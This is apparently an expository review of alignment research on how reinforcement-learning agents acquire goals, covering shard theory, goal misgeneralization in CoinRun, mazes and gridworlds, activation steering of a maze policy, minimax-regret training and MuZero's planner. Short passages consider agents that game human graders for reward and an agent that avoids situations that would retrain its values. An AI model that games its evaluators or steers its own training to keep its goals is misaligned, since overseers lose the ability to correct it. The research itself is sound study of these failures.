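Barnett calls this a switch-case agent, after the programming construct that picks a block of code according to the value of a variable. If the pad is blue and a crater is red, the lander steers competently into the crater, although no part of it ranks one outcome above another. Learning more about the world wouldn't help, because the agent located the red ground correctly. Barnett notes that we could equally well describe it as mistaken about the pad or as having a goal opposed to ours.

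Barnett argues that such an agent could be highly capable if its outer switch chose between subroutines such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris", some of which could run powerful searches. Even if every search works perfectly, the agent could still fail because the switch misclassifies the situation and calls the wrong subroutine.

Hubinger replied that this is "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement" and fits the mesa-optimization framework quite neatly. Hubinger accepted that simple agents without search can fail the way the lander does. Hubinger was "pretty uncertain", but thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization.

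Barnett answered with the example of a person who is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could describe this person as maximising a strange objective, but it is more natural to say that they are following a conditional instruction. The distinction matters in practice because a tool that looks inside an agent for the objective of its search could miss the switch between goals. Hubinger thought a fixed switch would be fairly easy to find and read, but that it would be harder to deal with an agent whose objective depends on the results of its own optimisation and changes as it runs, as human goals seem to.

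Barnett is right about the lander itself, since it does no search that an objective could guide. For larger agents, the answer depends on how many conditions the supposed objective needs. An objective with three conditions is a useful description if it predicts the agent's choices in thousands of new situations. But if every new situation needs another condition, the "objective" is only a copy of the policy. A commenter described an agent close to the first case. It cries when it is in pain, approaches an attractive mate when it sees one, and otherwise searches for the action that will give it the most grandchildren. It would be much the same agent without the two reflexes.

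### Shard theory and the role of reward

Shard theory, which Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others began to publish in 2022, treats an agent's values as a collection of learned computations called shards. Each shard influences the agent's decisions in certain kinds of situation because training reinforced it in similar ones. A mouse might have a cheese shard that is strong when cheese is nearby and a corner shard that guides its behaviour when it isn't. Some shards may be plain reflexes, but others steer towards an outcome by whatever route is open, so a shard can be more than a heuristic in the strict sense. The theory conflicts with the simple-goal hypothesis because an agent made of shards has no single evaluation that applies in every situation.

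Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) supplies the account of training behind this picture. It concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make well-rewarded actions more probable. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, an action a taken in state s changes the weights by

Δθ = α G ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here α is a small step size, G is the return that followed, and the remaining term is the direction of weight change that makes that action more probable in that state. The return only scales the change. The formula doesn't require the agent to represent the return or have it as a goal.

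Suppose a human trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. According to Turner, the button presses strengthen computations such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so there was no such motive for training to strengthen. Turner therefore sees no reason why the robot would seize the button.

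Turner rejects the common argument that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects them for high reward. Training, Turner replies, selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the place that earns reward is always the only red thing in view, training favours an agent that heads for red things just as much as one that pursues reward. Theorems show that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume far more exploration than is realistic, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

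The main objection is that selection stops being neutral once reward differs from success at the task. For example, because human graders make mistakes, an agent that chooses whatever it expects the grader to score highest will repeatedly earn slightly more reward than one that simply does the task. Gradient descent should therefore come to favour the first agent.

One reply is that agents learn only from what they try. An agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, might come to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it can foresee that getting the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and keep seeking raspberries. But such an agent could presumably also foresee the reward of 100, and a planner designed to act on predicted reward would get the blueberry. In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient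 methods, which excludes such planners.

Even if Turner is right about reward, an agent could have one simple goal, such as a clean room. Turner's essay supports the heuristics hypothesis only through its claim that reinforcement acts locally, on whatever the agent was computing in the situation at hand.

Wentworth thinks the compression argument probably rules out a collection of computations that each activate in particular situations. Vendrov quotes Wentworth's version of that argument as one he disputes, so the disagreement again depends on whether training favours solutions that use less space. Another problem is that shard theory, with enough shards, could explain almost any behaviour after the fact. It is more convincing when it makes an unusual prediction beforehand, as it did for a maze-solving mouse.

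### The maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, examines the internals of one of these mice. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, placing the cheese on a random free square within a top-right region whose size varied by network, from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15. The paper concentrates on the network trained with the 5 × 5 region. This network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps. It receives an image of the whole maze and returns a probability for each move. It has no memory and no built-in planner.

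The 5 × 5 region makes this a better test than cheese in a fixed corner, because a mouse that only goes to the corner will often miss the cheese. If training found the simplest goal that earned full reward, we might therefore expect this mouse to seek cheese everywhere.

Mini and colleagues found that when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and in some mazes it reached neither. In one maze, the mouse set off for the corner even though it was only three squares north of the cheese.

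A defender of a single goal could answer that "go to the top-right region, then to the cheese" is short and earns full reward in training. That does fit much of the behaviour, so the details of when the mouse chose cheese are important. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that knew three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The distances were:

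- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The last of these was the unusual prediction, because the behaviour of an agent that maximises discounted reward should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on how close it looks. If the cheese is just behind a wall and the way round takes thirty steps, its closeness in the image does not affect the return. Shard theory suggested that cheese that looked close would activate cheese-seeking anyway, and Turner proposed the test before the project began. The effect appeared even when the statistical model controlled for the number of steps, and the findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen of the other networks.

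This is good evidence that the mouse's choices depend on its situation in a way that reward alone doesn't explain. It is weaker evidence against a single goal, because a mouse whose only goal is cheese but that estimates path lengths poorly might use straight-line distance as a rough guide. Another result fits shard theory less well. A longer blog post on the same project reports that, with the other distances held fixed, the mouse was more likely to choose cheese when the decision square was far from the corner. The team had expected the opposite and could not fully explain the result.

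Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its output is 32,768 numbers, called activations, arranged in 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. In 11 of the channels, high activations appeared at the grid position corresponding to the cheese and moved when the cheese moved.

To test whether the rest of the network used this information, the team replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most probable move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though they seem to carry a little other information too.

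The team could also steer the mouse. They set one activation in one channel to +5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding point, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect for a square n steps away, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly to it:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. For a ten-step path, this difference doubles the chance of completing it without a detour, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Putting real cheese on a square steered the agent there more reliably than either edit, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking parts that the team didn't find. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to steer the agent towards.

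In another experiment, they recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse avoid the corner. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

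Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals, with redundant and distributed representations. The behaviour supports this more directly than the steering results do. A cheese vector usually failed in other mazes unless their cheese was in or near the same place, so subtracting one may hide the cheese at that location, which would also change the behaviour of a mouse that cared only about cheese. The corner vector is stronger evidence for several goals, since a pure cheese-seeker shouldn't have one.

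A master's student at the University of Cape Town extended this work to an agent with several targets, in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* In the game Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, each of which opens a lock, before it can reach a gem. The student removed the locks and put the keys and the gem at the ends of four separate corridors. The agent went for the now useless blue key 93% of the time, whereas an agent that only wanted the gem would have gone straight to it.

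The agent used the same channels for every target, at different levels of activation. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. It could still navigate the maze. Shifts this large put the network into states it would never normally enter, so they may not change the target in the same way the agent does. The agent prefers the blue key without any intervention, which looks like a habit that persisted after it stopped being useful. But the agent might instead value the keys themselves.

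### Moving weights in the Craftax agent

Thomas Bush's *Searching for Goals* looks for goals in an agent trained on Craftax, a game that offers more possible goals than a maze does. Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and earns reward for a series of increasingly difficult achievements. Bush hoped that such a game would encourage long-range reasoning that could serve different goals. If so, an experimenter might be able to find where the agent stores its current goal and replace it, which Wentworth had called "retargeting the search". The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and access to a stretch of past observations. It trained for 1 billion steps with a model-free method.

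Bush first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's activations, to predict which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation, because an agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next. The results therefore gave no evidence that the activations held information about the goal beyond what was in the observation. Bush also tried to steer the agent using the probes' directions, but it did not adopt other goals.

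This negative result is useful, but it covers only goals that Bush thought of and that a linear classifier could decode. Without the comparison with raw observations, the probes' accuracy would have looked like a positive result.

Bush then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on altered rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while heavily penalizing changes to the weights. He copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy. This produced agents that hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water.

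Bush thinks the agent more likely has reflexes tied to particular goals. Another explanation is that these weights evaluate how well actions serve a goal, and that Bush had turned up the evaluation for cows. But a planner that could work towards any goal should have one shared set of weights that specifies the goal, and an experimenter should be able to set it to anything. Bush found separate sets for specific goals. The behaviour also looked like an immediate association rather than the result of long-term planning. Retraining the agent to gather coal may only have strengthened its existing coal-gathering heuristics, so that they overrode the others more often.

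He calls the results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal-relevant information that people could use to control it. Most of the altered rewards were for things the original game already rewarded the first time the agent did them. The experiment therefore shows that an existing skill can be promoted, but not what would happen with a goal new to the agent. The small number of changed weights is also less surprising than it sounds, because the training penalized changes, which favors solutions that alter few weights.

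Neither the maze network nor the Craftax agent had a built-in planner, so they are limited evidence about agents that do. The maze network turns an image directly into a move, so a habit of responding to cheese that looks close can affect behaviour immediately. If the same mouse had a tree search, the search would count the steps to any cheese within its depth, and that count could override the habit. Beyond that depth, the habit could survive in the learned value function, as a high score for squares that look close to cheese. Lacking a built-in planner doesn't guarantee that an agent will rely on heuristics, however, since the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan without one.

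## The case that training data and salient features decide the goal

Suppose a mouse has learned exactly one goal, though many others would have earned the same reward. According to the salience hypothesis, which goal it learned depends on how often the agent met situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, how easily its network could pick up the features each goal refers to, and what the network had learned beforehand. Someone who knew all this could then predict the goal without working out which candidate has the shortest description.

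In research on image classifiers, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and Fel, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the correct label in training, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Networks sometimes rely on a highly available feature even though another one predicts the label better. If the cheese is in the corner in 95% of mazes, the cheese predicts reward better than the corner does, but the corner may be more available. The two properties are not independent, since in experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a misleading feature became more available when it agreed with the correct label more often.

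### CoinRun and the coin that moved

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), described the first experiments designed to make agents pursue the wrong goal. A later paper by Langosco and colleagues gives the full details.

In the CoinRun experiment, the coin was worth 10 points and lay against the wall at the far right of every training level. In the test levels, the team put it in a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies competently on its way to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

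An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5%. They think the small difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same agent with the coin visible and invisible, and it earned nearly the same reward both times.

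When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test. A commenter on the original post estimates that they missed about a third as many. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position in every training level. Placing it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that went for the coin wherever it was.

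jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the agents learned to run to the end because the actions are so simple: the agent just has to move as far right as possible. A preference for simplicity does predict the original result, but the commenter noticed a difficulty with the 2% result. If moving right is much simpler than seeking the coin, it should take many counterexamples to dislodge it. Going to the top-right corner of a maze is harder than moving right, so it has less of an advantage over seeking cheese, and a few counterexamples might be enough.

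In the maze experiments, by contrast, the agents kept using location as a guide until the top-right region that held the cheese, whose size Langosco and colleagues varied, was quite large. This is probably because a mouse that goes to the region first and then looks for the cheese loses little reward while the region is small, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level loses all 10 points. Simplicity may favour a proxy, but whether training removes it also depends on how much reward the agent loses by following it.

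The CoinRun network also learned two different proxies, one in each of its outputs. The *actor*, which chooses the moves, learned to move right. The *critic*, a value function that training uses to improve the actor, learned to value reaching the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

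This result is hard to explain with any rule that assigns one simplest goal to each training environment. It is easier to explain if the actor and the critic each learned whatever made its own task easiest. Moving right works for the actor nearly everywhere in a level. The critic has to estimate how close the reward is, and a large wall is a good sign that the reward is near.

### Keys, shields and a misleading partner

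In the game Keys and Chests, an agent explores a maze and earns reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display in the corner of the screen.

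A simplicity rule doesn't clearly predict that the agent would learn to value keys, since "open chests" is as short as "collect keys". Langosco and colleagues point out that the chance to collect a key comes up more often than the reward itself, which can make collecting keys easier to learn. The training data also matter. Keys were scarce in training, so almost every key soon led to an opened chest, and picking one up was a reliable sign of reward to come.

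Monster Gridworld, the earlier example, works in a similar way. Shah and colleagues designed this game, in which the agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for meeting a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them.

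Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that trains only on these steps does equally well whether it always prefers shields to apples or prefers them only while there are monsters. In the test, the agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps, which had seen the grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

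*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* appeals to simplicity, which predicts the direction of this error but not its size. The agents trained on 25 steps took fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Partial learning explains this intermediate behaviour more easily than a choice of the shortest goal does. These agents had found some apples in training and had never earned points for a shield, so the data contained some evidence for the intended goal.

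These results show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is, because the designers adjusted the game until the failure appeared. In the discussion of the blog post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a team member recalls having to change the set-up quite a bit. In one early version, the agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster.

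Shah and colleagues also describe an unintended case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected more and more negative reward. Copying a visible partner had always worked in training, and it is easier than working out the order from rewards. The agent probably wasn't seeking reward, because it could see its reward falling and would have had good reason to stop following the bot.

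### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which left out mazes where the red line blocked the way. It seemed to have learned to look for a colour rather than a shape.

Colour is arguably simpler than shape because it is directly present in the image, whereas a network has to learn to recognise shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed that shrinking the original maze images to the size the agent sees made the lines disappear about half of the time but the gems only about a fifth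 of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours.

The 100 agents trained in this maze differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, as if they were now choosing by shape.

The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line in either. If it relies on the red grid, a green line is hard to see and the yellow gem is the obvious target. If it relies on the green grid, it can see both objects and may choose the line because of its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent choice between colour and shape depends largely on which grid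 the agent happened to use.

To test this, they trained another 100 agents on a plain black background. About as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse, and many had no strong preference. Differences in this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents favoured a yellow gem over a red line, so the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the behaviour. Of a further 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

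A simplicity rule stated in everyday concepts such as colour and shape can't predict these results, but a rule based on the size of regions in parameter space does better. If networks that read the red grid and networks that read the green grid fill regions of similar size, some training runs should end in each region, and rare outcomes should come from small regions. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody measured the regions. The experiment also shows that we can learn little from a single training run about which goal a training method tends to produce.

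### When rare situations leave a proxy in place

The coin experiments suggest that a small share of levels in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the true goal lead to different behaviour can be enough to change what an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse when a small share might not be enough. They class every level as either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. In a distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than some amount C of the true return, where returns lie between 0 and 1.

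Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, where β is larger. Real training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose that it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Stated in full, their first theorem says:

If α ≤ ε, some policy that scores within ε of the best in training will, after deployment, pursue the proxy perfectly and lose more than βC of the true return.

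Suppose that 1% of the training mazes have cheese away from the corner, that training tolerates an average shortfall of up to 0.02, and that 90% of the mazes after deployment have cheese away from the corner. In each of these mazes, the best route earns 0.8, but a corner-seeking mouse averages only 0.3, from attempts in which it happens to run into the cheese on its way, so its regret is 0.5. Its average regret across all training mazes is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, well below the tolerated 0.02. After deployment, its average regret is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

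A different training objective rules this mouse out. *Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose regret is lowest under the worst possible mix of levels:

minimise over π: max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Here π is the policy, Λ is a mix of levels that an adversary chooses after seeing the policy, and G is the average regret on that mix. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's regret would be 0.5. A mouse that always took the best route to the cheese would have no regret in any maze. With a tolerance of 0.02, training can accept only policies with a regret of at most 0.02 on every mix. After deployment, a mouse with such a policy has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mazes the adversary could have chosen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result in their second theorem.

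The designers don't have to know in advance which proxy the agent might learn, but they must be able to generate the distinguishing levels, and the reward has to be correct in them. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of levels that the adversary couldn't choose.

Both theorems describe only which policies a training objective permits. To find out which ones training actually produces, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in three small worlds:

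- *Cheese in the Corner*, where the proxy is the top-left corner.
- *Cheese on a Dish*, where the cheese usually sits on a dish and the proxy is the dish.
- *Keys and Chests*, where levels with 3 keys and 10 chests leave the proxy nearly undetectable, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly reveal it.

With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests* kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In *Cheese on a Dish*, about 1% was enough.

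The team also tried methods that approximate minimax regret by storing levels in which the agent seems to have high regret and training it on those levels more often. One method also makes altered copies of the stored levels. In *Cheese in the Corner*, all of the methods worked when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination made altered copies and used a separate program to calculate the best possible return in each level. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the team tested, down to 0.001%.

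The methods worked less well when they had to estimate regret from the agent's own past results. In *Keys and Chests*, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance in a level with few chests, so its best result there is a poor guide to what is possible. The method that made altered copies of levels did worse than ordinary training there. When training started with no distinguishing levels, success depended on whether the alterations could create some. In practice, the guarantee depends on finding the rare levels and detecting that the agent is doing badly in them.

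These results support the claim that the training data help decide the goal, but they don't count against a preference for simplicity, because the idealised learner that Elliott and colleagues describe also gives up a simple policy sooner when that policy loses more reward. The tenfold difference between the corner and the dish is more informative, because the share of distinguishing levels doesn't explain it. It may be harder to train these networks to stop relying on a fixed place than on an object. The proxy could also lose more reward in one world than in the other.

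### Goals learned in sequence

Brown and Young studied agents that learn one goal after another. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes with random walls and saw each maze as a colour image. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Each goal was one of 12 objects, which combined a colour (black, red or blue) with a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring).

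They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This added 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108. Another 190 agents trained with *distractors* in at least some cases, which brought the total to 298. A distractor is a second object in the maze that has no effect on the reward.

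Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included one new colour and two new shapes. They ran 100 episodes with each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

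P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs that were not near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7% of the time. For example, an agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds would usually prefer crosses to diamonds too.

This is good evidence that the agents' preferences carry over from one pair to another, but weaker evidence that each agent had a single goal. Each pair's result is averaged over many random mazes, so differences caused by the walls or by the distance to each object largely cancel out. A mouse that went for whichever object looked closer, with a bias towards crosses, could also have consistent scores. The simple-goal hypothesis requires an agent to use the same evaluation in every maze, and the experiment doesn't show this.

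Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour, and that the cross had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the walls were also black.

Early preferences also survived later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and hindered the learning of new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red even more, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. In such cases,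 reversing the two stages could significantly change the final preferences. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no features in common.

### A model of how preferences build up

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of each network with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list φ of ten zeros and ones that records its colour and shape. If w is the list of latent variables, the value of an object is

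v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. It specifies how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature spills over to others. The model predicts that an agent alone in a maze with an object will reach it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

The model simulates training by adjusting w step by step to make reaching the goal more likely. The adjustment also favours unpredictable behaviour, with weight τ. The two effects balance when the goal's value is 1/τ. Fitting the model to all the agents gives τ = 0.698, so the target value is about 1.43 and the predicted chance of reaching the goal is about 81%.

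If each stage of training continues until the goal reaches its target value, and there is no distractor, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of the target. The rest of the formula divides this shortfall among the latent variables, with most of the change going to the goal's more salient features. Geometrically, training is a projection that moves w to the nearest point where the goal has its target value. The formula does not remove a preference just because the agent no longer needs it.

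An object's value is the sum of the values for its colour and shape. The fitted matrix gives the following values for a red diamond and a red cross if all the latent variables start at zero, which is slightly above the fitted starting point.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
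| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Training on the red cross alone raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red, because crosses are more salient. But after training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. This is only 0.83 short of the target, and about a third of that increase goes to red. The value of crosses therefore ends up at 0.36, compared with 0.97 after training on the red cross alone, while the value of diamonds hardly changes. With the order reversed, crosses finish at 0.82. The formula thus reproduces how early preferences survive, shared features grow stronger and training order affects the result.

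Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal presented with the first. Brown and Young compare their model to the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of this kind of learning.

The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young rated how closely its predictions matched the observed choices, on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the best possible set of separate scores for every agent and object. The model reaches 79%. A version that uses only the last stage of training reaches 59%, so an agent's earlier training matters. A version that uses both goals but ignores their order reaches 78%. Order can make a large difference in particular cases, as with the red cross, but it explains little of the variation across the agents.

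In the most impressive test, the model was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, yet it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages much better than the version that uses only the last stage of training.

### Whether this refutes a bias towards simplicity

No fixed ranking of goals by simplicity could explain all these results, whether it places "yellow" above "line" or "line" above "yellow". Langosco and colleagues found that colour usually beat shape, and Brown and Young found the reverse. The two studies used different networks, objects and images. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that even the choice of colour grid can turn an apparent preference for colour into a preference for shape.

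The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that training favours whatever is simple for a particular network processing a particular kind of image. Crosses might be simple for Brown and Young's agents but hard for others. Brown and Young largely avoid circularity by estimating salience from one group of agents and using it to predict the preferences of another, but their method still requires training and testing similar agents first. Nobody has shown that a measure of description length or parameter volume, computed from the architecture alone, would predict the same saliency matrix.

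The survival of early preferences is harder to explain by simplicity. An agent training on red crosses doesn't need to value blue, so a strong preference for compact solutions might be expected to remove that value. One could reply that training favours a simple solution to everything the agent has encountered, including the blue diamonds of the first stage. The success of the version that ignores order fits this reply fairly well, but the cases where order matters do not. If only simplicity and total reward determined what the agent learned, it would end up with the same preferences whichever goal came first.

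Longer training could help settle this. Brown and Young mention research suggesting that networks trained for long enough can overcome their early reliance on easy features. If an agent's preference for blue faded over 300 million steps of training on red crosses, that would suggest a slow pressure towards simpler solutions. If the preference remained, that would suggest the agent's training history matters more. Repeating each training run with several random seeds would also help, because Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Their broad patterns rest on many agents, but any one agent's preferences could be partly due to chance.

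### What changes for an agent that plans

None of the CoinRun, maze and grid agents described here had a built-in planner. Langosco and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and Brown and Young used PPO, a model-free method that adjusts a network's policy directly. Shah and colleagues used another model-free method, V-MPO, for CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. Some of these networks might have learned to plan, but none of the experiments tested for it. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

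The theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concern only how well a policy performs, not how it chooses its actions, so they still apply to agents that plan. If distinguishing levels are rare enough, a planner that searches for routes to the corner performs well enough to pass ordinary training, just as a mouse that heads there by habit does.

The experiments on salience apply less directly to planners. A planner's learned parts still have to extract features from images, so they could easily come to rely on a colour grid or a conspicuous shape, but the search could change how that affects behaviour. In CoinRun, the critic's preference for the wall didn't directly influence the agent's moves, and the agent ran through the wall. If a tree search had used the same critic to compare future positions, it might have stopped the agent at the wall.

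Planning could also make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of its environment and one of reward. A better model of the environment would normally help the agent in unfamiliar situations, but if its model of reward is systematically biased, the improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong outcome.

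## Where a goal could be stored in an agent with a built-in planner

The agents in the coin, maze and grid experiments turn an image directly into a move, so nobody can identify the part that evaluates outcomes, if there is one. An agent with a built-in planner is easier to analyse because its designers wrote the search and know which learned numbers determine the branch it chooses. In MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, these numbers are a predicted reward, a predicted value and a prior preference for each action. Any of the three could contain a single goal, part of one or a collection of heuristics.

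### How MuZero chooses an action

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules, and it set a new record across 57 Atari video games, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. AlphaZero searches with a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero has to learn a substitute, which consists of three networks:

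- The *representation network* h turns recent observations into a set of numbers called the hidden state: s₀ = h(observations).
- The *dynamics network* g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: r_k, s_k = g(s_{k−1}, a_k).
- The *prediction network* f takes a hidden state and gives a policy prior and a value: p_k, v_k = f(s_k). The policy prior is a probability for each possible next action, and the value is an estimate of the return from that point on.

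A mouse built this way would turn the picture of its maze into a hidden state, imagine going left, and rate the result, without ever having to reconstruct the picture. Training doesn't require the hidden state to match the maze's real state, as long as it supports good predictions of rewards, values and policies.

The planner is a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations, 50 per decision in Atari games and 800 in board games. Each simulation starts from the present state and follows the tree down until it reaches a state that the search hasn't examined yet. It adds this state to the tree and asks the prediction network for its value. On the way down, it always takes the action with the highest score:

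score(a) = Q(a) + w · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

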